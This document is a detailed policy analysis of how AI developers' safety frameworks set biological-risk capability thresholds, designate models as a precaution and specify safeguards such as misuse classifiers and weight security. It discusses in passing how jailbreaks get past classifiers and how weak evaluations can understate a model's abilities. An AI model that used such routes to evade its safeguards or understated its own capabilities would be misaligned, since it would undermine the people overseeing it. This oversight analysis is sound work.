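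Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta each scored 50% on describing capability thresholds in words. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on quantifying those thresholds, typically because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without specifying how much help is meaningful.

No company scored as high as 25% for defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. Meta scored highest, at 22%, for listing the catastrophes it wants to prevent. OpenAI defines severe harm in deaths and dollars but doesn't state what probability of such harm it would accept.

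It's easier to see what is missing with a worked example. Let *T* be the added yearly chance of a mass-casualty attack that a company will tolerate, *N* the number of serious attempts per year, *u* the amount by which the unprotected model raises each attempt's chance of success, and *q* the fraction of that help that gets past the safeguards. For small risks, the company stays within its tolerance if

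*N* × *u* × *q* ≤ *T*.

As an example with invented numbers, if *T* is one in 1,000 and *N* is 10, a model without safeguards (*q* = 1) reaches the threshold when it adds one chance in 10,000 to each attempt. A model that adds one chance in 100 needs safeguards that stop 99% of the help. Once a company has published *T*, the threshold and the required strength of the safeguards follow from it, and anyone can challenge the steps used to derive them.

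The same example shows why companies might hesitate. An experiment would need about 10,000 participants to expect even one extra success at the threshold, and *N*, the number of attempts a year, is a guess. If it were 100, the threshold would be ten times lower. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may not exist yet. A framework that copied the best existing provision for each criterion would score 75% on governance, where companies can borrow practices from banks and airlines, but only 39% on analyzing and evaluating risk.

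The study has limits as a guide to revisions. The researchers scored what companies had written, and a company may do more or less than it promises. They also checked whether a commitment was present without judging its quality. A company can score well for defining a threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model, so a rising score doesn't mean that the threshold has tightened. Different scorers could reasonably give different scores, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third.

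The scores also can't be compared directly with the 2024 ratings. Anthropic's 2024 rating of 1.9 out of 5 converts to 38%, but the 2024 ratings drew on everything a company had published, while the later scores covered only its framework. Anthropic's later score of 34% is for version 2.2 of its RSP, which predates the 2026 rewrites.

### Google DeepMind's reference scenarios

DeepMind revised its framework while SaferAI was grading it, so the researchers could see how the new wording affected the score. They compared version 2.0, from February 2025, with version 3.0, from September 2025.

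| Threshold | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and other CBRN weapons | Refers to "dual-use scientific protocols" and a "self-replicating CBRN agent" | Refers to "uplift in reference scenarios" |
| Cyberattacks | Two levels with quantitative benchmarks | One level |
| AI research | Substantially faster progress, for example twice the 2020–2024 rate | Substantially faster progress than "historical rates" |

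A dual-use protocol is a laboratory procedure that has both peaceful and harmful uses. A biologist who read version 2.0 could choose some of these protocols, ask a model for help with them, and judge whether the model was near the threshold. To do the same with version 3.0, the biologist would need to know the scenarios. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) refers to "specific scenarios" the company has developed for each kind of risk, but Stelling and colleagues found that only Meta and xAI had published concrete threat scenarios or the steps leading to harm.

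The researchers lowered DeepMind's marks on two criteria because of the new definitions. DeepMind ended with 25% for describing its capability thresholds, half of what Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got, and 10% for describing its risk tolerance. It got 25% partly because it had only one level for most risks, with no lower level to trigger a milder response. The researchers also deducted marks because the new version let the company weigh its risks against those of its competitors.

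Google DeepMind (2025), by contrast, announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions to identify the threats that deserve the strictest treatment, and that it would continue to apply safeguards before models reached those levels. Both descriptions could be accurate. If the scenarios are detailed, the threshold may now be clearer to DeepMind's own staff than it was before, but vaguer to everyone else.

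It is therefore hard to tell whether DeepMind raised or lowered the threshold. The new wording could cover help unrelated to protocols, such as advice on buying materials without attracting attention. It could also exclude a model that explains protocols well but doesn't get anyone through a whole scenario. Only DeepMind can determine whether the threshold went up or down, which is a loss even if the answer is reassuring.

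Version 3.1 restored some structure in April 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a lower "tracked" level for CBRN risks that are significant but not yet severe, which addresses the complaint about having a single level. It also added a glossary and described the steps of a risk assessment in more detail. Version 3.0 had used "if, for example" to introduce its conditions for accepting the risk of a model that had reached a threshold, and version 3.1 shortened this to "if". That edit may matter more than its size suggests, because the old wording left room for unwritten conditions.

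The alert thresholds, by contrast, became less specific. DeepMind sets these below a critical level to warn it when a model is getting close. In version 3.0 they were mostly based on evaluation results, with an exception for AI research. In version 3.1 they may also draw on expert opinion and other information. If a model reaches an alert threshold but DeepMind judges that it is still far from the critical level and that the risk remains acceptable, the company may respond by updating the threshold. That's sensible when the old threshold was too low, which a new model will often reveal. But an outsider who doesn't know where the threshold was can't tell whether DeepMind is correcting it or making an excuse.

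### What the AI Safety Index adds

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about twice a year. Its July *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that thresholds are "rarely quantitative" and that the public has little chance to scrutinize what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. The institute noted that this weakness had persisted since earlier editions. It advised Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. DeepMind had published version 3.1 three months earlier.

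Anthropic's safety framework got a B-, OpenAI's a C+, DeepMind's a C, Meta's a C- and xAI's a D. The reviewers praised Meta's threat modeling in general but considered its framework inadequate on chemical and biological risks.

The Index is weaker confirmation of SaferAI's findings than a fully independent assessment would be. Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on evidence that SaferAI supplied, so the two organizations could share blind spots. The grading was separate, and the seven experts who took part could weigh the indicators as they chose, though not all of them graded every area. A B- for a framework therefore reflects the graders' views on pause commitments and oversight as well as on thresholds.

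An exact threshold does little to constrain a developer if nothing has to happen when a model crosses it. SaferAI had given xAI partial credit for defining catastrophe numerically, as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. But the Index found that no procedure connected xAI's thresholds to its decisions about releasing models, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

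### The case for leaving thresholds loose

A score on a fixed test depends on how hard the tester tries. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. If the threshold had been a particular score, a company could have stayed below it by testing badly. That is harder when the threshold is defined by what attackers could achieve, because critics can object that the tests underestimate the model.

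Fixed tests also become too easy as models improve, but that's a weaker argument for vague thresholds than it seems, because an outdated test errs on the side of caution until it's replaced. Suppose a company promises safeguards for any model that scores 80% on a virology quiz, and a few years later every model scores 95%. The quiz no longer distinguishes the dangerous models from the others, so the company must protect all of them. That's expensive, and the company will want to rewrite the rule. A test that doesn't cover a route to harm is worse. A model could fail the virology quiz and still be very good at helping someone grow and spread a bacterium, and a company bound only by the quiz wouldn't have to add any safeguards.

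Another reason for discretion is that a detailed public list of the biological tasks that would worry a company could show an attacker which steps matter. This may justify keeping some of the tests secret, as Anthropic does with its list of concerning capabilities. But a company could still publish how many more novices would have to succeed with a model's help before it considered that help significant, because the number wouldn't help anyone make a weapon.

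A company could also commit to a fixed outcome without specifying the test. It might promise safeguards once a model raised novices' success at a confidential set of laboratory tasks from 10% to 30%, and let outside experts see the tasks. It could then replace outdated tasks without changing the promise. The obstacle is the cost of running trials with real people, and Future of Life Institute found that no company had run such trials on the flagship models it graded. Until companies do, they would have to estimate the number from cheaper tests, with a good deal of judgment. Even so, it would be harder to defend an estimate against a fixed figure than to defend a claim that the help is not "significant".

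Precise thresholds don't stop a company from changing them. Karnofsky, who had since joined Anthropic, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise its policy, however binding it looked. But outsiders can tell when a company removes a precise threshold. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyberattack tests exceeded the draft's thresholds, and in August it published a final framework without them. Stelling and colleagues could report this sequence only because the draft was exact enough to compare with the results. If xAI had written "meaningful uplift" in the draft, it could have kept the phrase and released the same model, and nobody could have shown that anything had changed.

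Auditors could make up for much of this loss. With access to a company's scenarios, tests and results, they could judge whether it had applied a loosely worded threshold honestly. On some criteria, SaferAI gives credit for outside audits even where a company has made no firm public promise. In the 2024 discussion, an Anthropic employee replied that no third party could yet do the job and called auditing "a fabricated option". A METR employee answered that METR had limited capacity, but that companies' willingness to share access and information was the bigger bottleneck. Anthropic's later versions provide for outside reviews of its risk reports, and the Future of Life Institute gave it credit for that. But the Index found in 2026 that almost no company in the industry obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations.

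## Did the revisions make it easier to designate a model as a precaution?

Anthropic's October 2024 revision made it easier by requiring the company to apply stronger safeguards unless it could show that a model was well short of the threshold. Uncertainty about a model therefore became a reason to apply them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also added safeguards without first finding that a model was dangerous, but it is hard to attribute this to changes in the wording of their policies. Anthropic's 2026 revisions appear to have made precautionary designation less likely at the upper threshold.

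### Two burdens of proof

A company can designate a model because it has found the capability or because it can't rule the capability out. Let *p* be the probability, given all the test results, that the model has the capability. A company that waits for a finding might designate a model when *p* reaches 90%, while one that designates any model in which it can't rule out the capability might do so at 10%. Suppose five successive models have *p* values of 2%, 8%, 25%, 60% and 95% (invented numbers). The first company designates only the fifth model, while the second starts with the third, even though both use the same definition of the threshold.

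The second company will often protect models that don't need it. There is a 75% chance that its third model lacks the capability. To see when the precaution is worthwhile, let *c* be the cost of the safeguards, including the legitimate biology questions they block, and *H* the harm they would prevent if the capability were real. On average the safeguards are worth their cost if

*p* × *H* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c*/*H*.

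If *H* is 20 times *c*, the company should designate at any probability above 5%. Because biological thresholds concern catastrophes, a low standard of proof is easy to defend when the safeguards impose little burden, but harder to defend when the safeguard is withholding the model. That may partly explain why Anthropic and OpenAI have made precautionary designations at the novice threshold but not at the upper one.

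Under Anthropic's first RSP, preset tests determined whether a model needed the higher standard. The sixfold buffer added some caution, but a badly designed test could still clear a dangerous model. Version 2.0 put the burden of proof on the company. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says the higher standard applies if models reach a threshold "or if we have not yet determined that they are sufficiently far below them". OpenAI's version 2 defines High by what a model can do for a novice, and the company described its precautionary approach in reports on particular models. DeepMind has used early warnings since its first framework.

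### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 under this rule in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3 protections, but had warned that near-future models might. Anthropic's tests of Opus 4 included long virology tasks, experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model, and trials with human participants. In one trial, people spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. They scored an average of 25% with only the internet and 63% with Opus 4 as well. Nobody carried out the plans, so the trial did not measure how much the model would help in a laboratory.

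Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Opus 4 while announcing that it had "not yet determined" whether the model required them. It later attributed this precaution to the model's improving test results. The company added classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block a narrow class of information about weapons, and offered rewards to people who found ways around them. It also added more than 100 security controls under the ASL-3 security standard. Earlier that month, it had excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that standard covers. One control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights, which would slow a thief because the weights are a very large file.

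Anthropic called its decision to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 proactive, and said its policy allowed it to deploy a model "under a higher standard than we are sure is needed". This understates the rule, which required ASL-3 unless the company had determined that Opus 4 was sufficiently far below the threshold.

The conditions for ending the precaution were also looser than the conditions for starting it. Anthropic said it might "remove or adjust" the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not surpassed the threshold. The general rule would require ASL-3 for a model just under the threshold, because the model isn't far below it, but this statement would let Anthropic remove the protections.

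### ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web, run commands and work with a user's files. In its system card, *ChatGPT agent*, OpenAI said it would treat the product as High for biology and chemistry and activate the associated safeguards. OpenAI said it lacked "definitive evidence" that the product could give beginners real help in causing severe biological harm, but chose "a precautionary approach".

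The news coverage did not make this distinction. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) reported that the classification "means the model can provide meaningful assistance" to novices, but OpenAI had said it had not established this.

*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a commentary on the release, found that ChatGPT Agent performed much like older models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI had released o3 in April, a day after publishing version 2 of its framework, and had not designated it High. OpenAI therefore made different decisions about two products with similar scores under the same text, so the rewording can't explain the difference.

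Other explanations are possible. The agent had more tools than a chatbot, and OpenAI mentioned "broader user reach and terminal access" among the agent's new risks. OpenAI may also have grown less confident that its tests could clear a model. Or it may have had its safeguards ready by July, since it is much easier for a company to admit that a model might be dangerous when it has the means to release that model anyway.

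The same commentary describes a more important change in OpenAI's safety argument. OpenAI had previously argued that its products were safe because they lacked dangerous capabilities, but it argued that ChatGPT Agent was safe because the safeguards worked. A failure of the safeguards therefore mattered in a way it hadn't before. OpenAI was also supposed to meet its High standard for protecting the model against theft.

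Precautionary designation soon became routine. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5* repeated almost the same wording for the model's reasoning version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant* later applied the High designation to the company's Instant series for the first time.

### Google DeepMind's alerts

Google DeepMind's alert thresholds allow it to flag a model without designating it as having reached a critical capability level. In August 2025, the model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for CBRN uplift, based on the technical knowledge it showed in some stages of some weapons scenarios. DeepMind did not conclude that the model had reached the critical level, but it began applying mitigations planned for that level and continued its assessment.

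DeepMind commits to less when a model triggers an alert than Anthropic did under its 2024 rule. Anthropic had to give a model close to the threshold the same safeguards as one that had crossed it, while DeepMind has more choice about how to respond. The April 2026 revision probably made alerts easier both to raise and to dismiss, because it widened the range of evidence and allowed DeepMind to update an alert threshold.

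### How good is the evidence?

All these decisions depend on tests that are better at ruling out dangerous capabilities in weak models than at confirming them in strong ones. The research group Epoch AI found in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that benchmarks, meaning closed questions that a computer grades, made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of DeepMind's. Epoch AI considered benchmarks the only evaluations that outsiders could easily compare between companies and over time, and the only ones whose published results they could clearly interpret.

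Once models pass most of the benchmarks, a company can no longer use the results to conclude that they are safe. Passing also gives it little reason to think they are dangerous, so any designation it makes is bound to be precautionary.

The company's burden of proof matters most here. In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024), Luca Righetti, a researcher on AI and biological risk, argued that OpenAI's test results didn't establish its conclusion that o1-preview, an early reasoning model, could not meaningfully help novices. The model had done at least as well as experts on a test about laboratory protocols. On a second test, OpenAI had published no expert score. On a third, the model did worse than experts, but without the tools they had used. A company following a "cannot rule it out" rule would have had to consider a designation, while one waiting for a finding could proceed without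 one, as OpenAI did.

Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey went further in a 2025 RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that companies underestimated the danger because they assumed that weapons work depends on tacit knowledge, or skill that people learn by doing and can't easily put into words. They thought that a model could explain much of this skill in writing, and that existing benchmarks overlooked the help models give to people who are already skilled. If they are right, the models that companies cleared in 2024 may already have warranted safeguards.

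SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, helped build several of the tests that the companies use. On one, the Virology Capabilities Test, experts averaged 22.1%, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% in September 2026. In another, a model must design DNA fragments that get past the checks of companies that sell synthetic DNA. Anthropic plans to drop that test because it increasingly doubts that a high score means the designs would work in a living cell.

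### A trial with 153 novices

Brent and McKelvey's argument about tacit knowledge needs laboratory testing, which Hong and colleagues carried out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic material. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who was in which group. The main measure was how many participants completed the core set of tasks.

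| | AI group | Internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed the core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at cell culture | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) |

The difference in completing the core tasks was not statistically significant, nor was the difference on any single task. However, the AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks and tended to get further through the tasks it didn't finish. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have reduced the likelihood of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it.

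With so few people finishing, the trial could easily have missed an important effect. If AI had truly doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have found a significant difference only about a quarter of the time. Real attackers might also have longer than a summer, and Anthropic's definition at the time assumed they had up to a year.

The laboratory trial is evidence against reading the 2025 designations as findings rather than precautions. Participants in Anthropic's planning trial scored two and a half times as high with Opus 4 as without it, but only nine of the 153 people in the laboratory trial finished the core tasks, and AI did not noticeably increase that number. The result also counts somewhat against Brent and McKelvey, because it suggests that written explanations don't get most beginners through the practical work.

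The designations are easier to justify as precautions. Even if a company had seen these results in advance, it couldn't have ruled out that its model doubled a novice's chances. But it might reasonably have thought the risk low enough for lighter safeguards, particularly if it counted only a tripling as significant help. The results don't establish much about the far more capable models of late 2026.

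### The upper threshold in 2026

Anthropic's 2024 rule applied to the upper threshold too. In November 2025 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.5 did not cross that threshold, but *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), a blog post about the release, pointed out that the company qualified this determination. Anthropic was finding the capability harder to rule out and, according to Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.5*, was giving priority to preparing for ASL-4, the next level of safeguards, for CBRN weapons.

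Three months later, version 3.0 changed how Anthropic makes these decisions. *Section 2*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the new policy puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic evaluated under the policy.

The effect became visible in June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. The system card, *Claude Fable 5*, placed the model below the upper threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That wording is close to the "significantly help" standard the company had dropped a month earlier.

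The 2024 rule would have required Anthropic to show that Mythos 5 was sufficiently far below the threshold, and a "much less clear" judgment seems to fall short of that. Anthropic withheld the designation but still restricted access to biology research that could serve both peaceful and harmful purposes. This gave users some of the protection that a precautionary designation would have brought, at a level Anthropic chose.

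In September, Anthropic published five automated biological evaluations of Mythos 5.1. The model passed the company's own mark for notable capability in four of them.

| Evaluation | Related threshold | Mark for notable capability | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Novice | 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Novice | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
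| Getting DNA designs past screening | Novice | Success with all 10 pathogens by at least one method | Success with 1 |
| Designing RNA sequences | Upper | Better than 75% of human participants | Passed |
| Predicting whether virus shells will assemble | Upper | Better than a specialized protein model | Passed |

Even so, Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model passes the novice threshold, and that it had "conservatively treated" earlier models as having reached it. It treated Mythos 5.1 the same way. It relied mainly on human judgment for the upper threshold. Biology experts who tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved them time and filled gaps in neighboring fields. Two chemistry experts compared it to a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it a zero. No expert gave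 it a 4, the score for help comparable to a world-leading expert's.

A harmless exercise gave less reassuring results. Five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, although the teams with plant disease specialists scored slightly higher overall. Anthropic agreed with the exercise's organizers that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. This result is uncomfortably close to the capability that the upper threshold covers, which is replacing scarce specialists, though the exercise tested only written plans for a single problem.

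Anthropic decided that the model's weaknesses outweighed these results. Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas, gave over-optimistic plans, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature, and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. The company said it was somewhat less confident than usual, because the experts had tested a version without safety training that seemed to have these faults more strongly than the released model.

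*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed the upper threshold. But it objected that the decision depended too much on the opinions of a few experts, possibly fewer than ten. It also estimated that humans had two to ten times the model's resources on the RNA task, so the model might have done better with more resources. Its main concern was that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it had given other organizations access to assess other kinds of risk. It recommended the approach SecureBio had taken with one of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the assessor sees the unpublished evidence, asks questions and publishes its conclusions.

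### Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2

Claude Opus 5.5 followed on September 22. Anthropic again used the word "treat", writing that "we treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities" but not CB-2 capabilities. It based this mostly on a comparison with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below the upper threshold. Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards it had introduced with Fable 5.

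In November Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the upper threshold either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quoted the results of two more planning exercises, one about viruses that infect bacteria and one about rare-earth metals. Of the 32 participants, 27 thought that without the model they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were.

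Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but objected that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides largely by feel, without specifying what result would have triggered the threshold. He expects that one day someone will find a way around the models' characteristic failures, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

His doubt is reasonable. Anthropic argues, roughly, that each model is a little better than the last and has most of the same faults, which works if the faults disappear gradually. But users might overcome them suddenly, for example by having several copies of a model criticize each other's plans. Every model already on the market would then become more dangerous at once, and testing the next model before release would reveal this too late. Anthropic found that better prompts and tools partly fixed the faults of Mythos 5.1, although the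 gaps in ideas and knowledge remained even after persistent effort. A low burden of proof at the upper threshold would provide some margin for such surprises.

### Earlier safeguards or an avoided finding?

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, is the clearest outside supporter of designating models as a precaution. NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT Agent as High "even without definitive evidence of risk" and recommended the same approach to other developers.

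Anthropic's record since then strengthens the case. In September 2026 the company was still unsure whether its models had reached the novice threshold. If it had waited for certainty before activating ASL-3, it would have sold increasingly capable models for 16 months with only the older protections. Those protections may have been enough, as the laboratory trial suggests for the earliest of these models, but relying on them by 2026 would have been a large risk.

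The opposing worry is that a company can use a precaution to avoid a finding that would embarrass it or bring other promises into force. A reader raised this, more as a question than an accusation, in a comment below *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The reader asked how a model that had reached ASL-3 differed from one that Anthropic treated as if it had, and whether the distinction meant that the company hadn't technically broken an earlier commitment. A finding about Opus 4 could have mattered under the original policy, which set a deadline for defining the next level's tests, but Anthropic had dropped that deadline in March 2025. Its replacement, a promise to reevaluate the thresholds whenever Anthropic upgraded its safeguards, applied with or without a finding.

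So there is little sign that Anthropic escaped a duty this way, but the public did lose some information. Anthropic now says it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold when the relevant safeguards are already in place. That is a sensible use of a safety team's time, but it means that governments deciding, for example, how strictly to regulate synthetic DNA learn only that a model "may cross" the threshold, even though Anthropic knows more about its models than anyone else.

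Despite fears that companies would withdraw provisional designations, Anthropic has so far kept its own. It has promised to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and still treats its leading models as having reached the novice threshold. But it can adjust the safeguards under a designation while leaving the designation in place, as it did in August 2026. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that reduced how often the system switched to a weaker model after a biology question by about 85%. Anthropic wanted to stop blocking harmless questions, such as those about lab results and symptoms. Outsiders can't easily check whether dangerous questions also get through more often as a result.

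Few named sources argue that rewording the frameworks made precautionary designation easier. NTI praised what OpenAI did but did not credit the text of version 2. The best argument for the claim is Anthropic's 2024 rule, which obliged the company to act on its doubts. OpenAI, by contrast, chose to act on its doubts about ChatGPT Agent, three months after releasing a model with similar scores without designating it.

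## What safeguards must follow when a threshold is reached?

Anthropic and OpenAI started with fairly concrete rules about safeguards, then replaced them with a duty to show, mostly to their own executives, that the safeguards were good enough. The newer rules focus on better questions, but make it harder for outsiders to tell when a company breaks them. Protection also fell in a few places. Anthropic narrowed its protection against theft by employees in May 2025, and in 2026 it turned an expected requirement for security against state attackers into a recommendation to the whole industry. Meta dropped its ban on releasing high-risk models and now allows release with safeguards.

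### From a list of measures to a case that they work

In its first RSP, Anthropic listed what it would do before training or releasing an ASL-3 model. World-class experts would have to try and fail to get dangerous help from the model, and Anthropic expected this testing to take at least "many dozens of hours" for each subject. The company would use classifiers to detect attempted misuse and keep records of prompts and answers, including those from its own employees' use. It would also tell other developers about vulnerabilities and limit knowledge of its training methods to staff who needed it.

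Version 2.0 replaced most of this list with criteria that the safeguards had to meet. Anthropic had to map the ways attackers might misuse the model, build several layers of defense, and show that it would find and fix jailbreaks quickly. It also had to specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk was within the accepted range. Anthropic documented all this in a Safeguards Report for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy. If they approved it, they had to tell the board before going ahead and review the approval at least once a year.

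| Subject | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' attempts to misuse the model | Must not produce information that "significantly enables" catastrophic misuse | Attackers must be "highly unlikely" to consistently get information that "greatly increases" their ability, compared with other available tools |
| Records of use | Kept for at least 30 days | Kept as long as necessary |
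| Fixing a jailbreak | Promptly, for example within half the time in which catastrophic harm could realistically occur | Promptly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in an attacker's ability |
| Theft by states | Must cost the state significant expense | Out of scope if the state targets Anthropic specifically |
| Telling other developers about vulnerabilities | Required | Not among the criteria |

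Outsiders could check whether Anthropic was following the first version of its policy because it included specific numbers. In Anthropic's example, if an attacker with a new jailbreak would need 20 days to get what they wanted, the company had ten days to fix it. Deleting records after three weeks would have broken the first version, but under version 2.0 Anthropic could argue that it didn't need to keep them any longer.

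However, a company can complete a list of measures without being safe. It can install a classifier that misses most dangerous requests and keep 30 days of records that nobody learns from. The first RSP guarded against this by requiring the experts to fail, so it was already partly based on results. Version 2.0 extended the focus on results to the rest of the safeguards, which is an improvement if the people judging the results are strict.

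One of the two changes that loosened the experts' test was the addition of the word "consistently". If a jailbreak works one time in twenty, Anthropic could now argue that attackers can't rely on it. This argument has some merit, because a weapons project needs a long series of correct answers. But a patient attacker can ask again, and an expert could check which answers were right.

The other change was the comparison with "other available tools", which has no fixed date, unlike the 2023 baseline that version 2.0 used for capabilities. If a rival released an equally capable model without safeguards, a jailbreak of Claude would add little to what attackers could already do. Weak safeguards could then pass the test even though Claude was still over the threshold. Anthropic may never have applied the 2024 test this way, but the wording allowed it.

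### The May 2025 change to ASL-3 security

Greenblatt had praised version 2.0 for naming the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop, including criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and almost all of Anthropic's employees. Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, 2025, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop "sophisticated" insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4.

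Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than hacking skill. The term covers anyone who has continuing access to the systems that process a model's weights, or who can request access for a limited time. Everyone else poses only a "basic" insider risk, which the standard still covers.

Greenblatt drew attention to the change the day after ASL-3 took effect, objecting that nobody outside the company knew how many employees it excluded. If Anthropic had 1,000 employees and 20 could request access, the change would be small, but if 600 could, the standard would no longer cover theft by most of the staff. Greenblatt guessed that the share could be high, because "systems that process model weights" might include almost any way of working with the weights other than through a tightly restricted interface.

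Greenblatt also doubted that Anthropic could still meet the rest of the standard. Anthropic still had to stop organized criminals, who often steal things by taking over an employee's account. Some defenses, such as physical security keys, stop a criminal who has only an employee's password but don't stop the employee. Once the criminal controls the employee's computer, however, stopping the criminal is almost as hard as stopping the employee. He added that employees can judge their company's security by asking how easily they could steal the weights themselves. Under the new text, an employee with access could find this easy without the company being in breach of the standard.

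Anthropic considered the change minor because it thought amateurs were more likely to jailbreak a model than to steal one. Greenblatt was "somewhat sympathetic" to this reasoning about biological weapons. He thought security mattered much more for AI research, because a hostile or careless developer could steal a model capable of a junior researcher's work and use it to speed up its own. ASL-3 security also applied to such models.

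He still had an answer to Anthropic's point about biology. Thieves might take a model because it is valuable for other reasons, and copies might then spread to amateurs, who wouldn't have to steal anything. The copies would become more dangerous as people found better ways to use them. How much this adds to the risk is unclear, because a thief who wanted to profit from a model would have good reason to keep it secret. But we can infer little from an attacker's skill about how he might get the model.

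Given the timing, Anthropic may have broken its policy. The RSP required ASL-3 security as soon as the company couldn't rule out that a model needed it. If Anthropic reached that point with Opus 4 before May 14, the stricter standard applied, and the company may not have met it. Greenblatt didn't claim that this had happened. Anthropic might have used temporary measures that met the old standard but were too expensive to keep, or it might have made its decision about Opus 4 after the change. He objected that outsiders had to trust the company's word that it had complied.

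One reader defended late changes in principle, arguing that if the risks become clear only as a model approaches release, a company may honestly conclude that a lower standard is enough. Greenblatt replied that companies publish these policies in advance partly so that others can object in time, and that weakening one just as it comes into force should count against a company unless it explains itself well. In this case, the public had eight days before the change took effect. The reader largely accepted Greenblatt's argument and suggested a public comment period before any change takes effect.

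Greenblatt wrote that a temporary drop in security for Opus 4 was not "that big of a deal", and that OpenAI's and Google's best models were about as likely to need ASL-3 but had much worse protections. The episode is better evidence of how easily a company can change its safeguards than of the danger from Opus 4. The change was also a clear loosening, because version 2.0 required Anthropic to stop every insider covered by version 2.2, as well as some that version 2.2 left out.

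On the day Opus 4 was released, the journalist Garrison Lovely reported on a different gap, Anthropic's dropped promise to define ASL-4 and its warning tests in advance. By then, Anthropic had defined the capabilities that would require ASL-4 but had not published the tests or the safeguards. According to *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated", and the company later said its current policy did define the ASL-4 thresholds. Lovely replied that the original promise had also covered the warning tests. Anthropic had ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4, so the gap didn't leave that model short of protection, but it mattered for later models.

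### What Anthropic promises now

Anthropic never published the ASL-4 safeguards it had planned for its upper biological threshold. In 2026 it adopted a table that separates what it will do from what it thinks every developer should do.

| Threshold | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026): Anthropic's plan | Version 3.4 (2026): recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | ASL-3 standards against misuse and theft | Maintain or improve the existing ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe; precautions against opportunistic theft |
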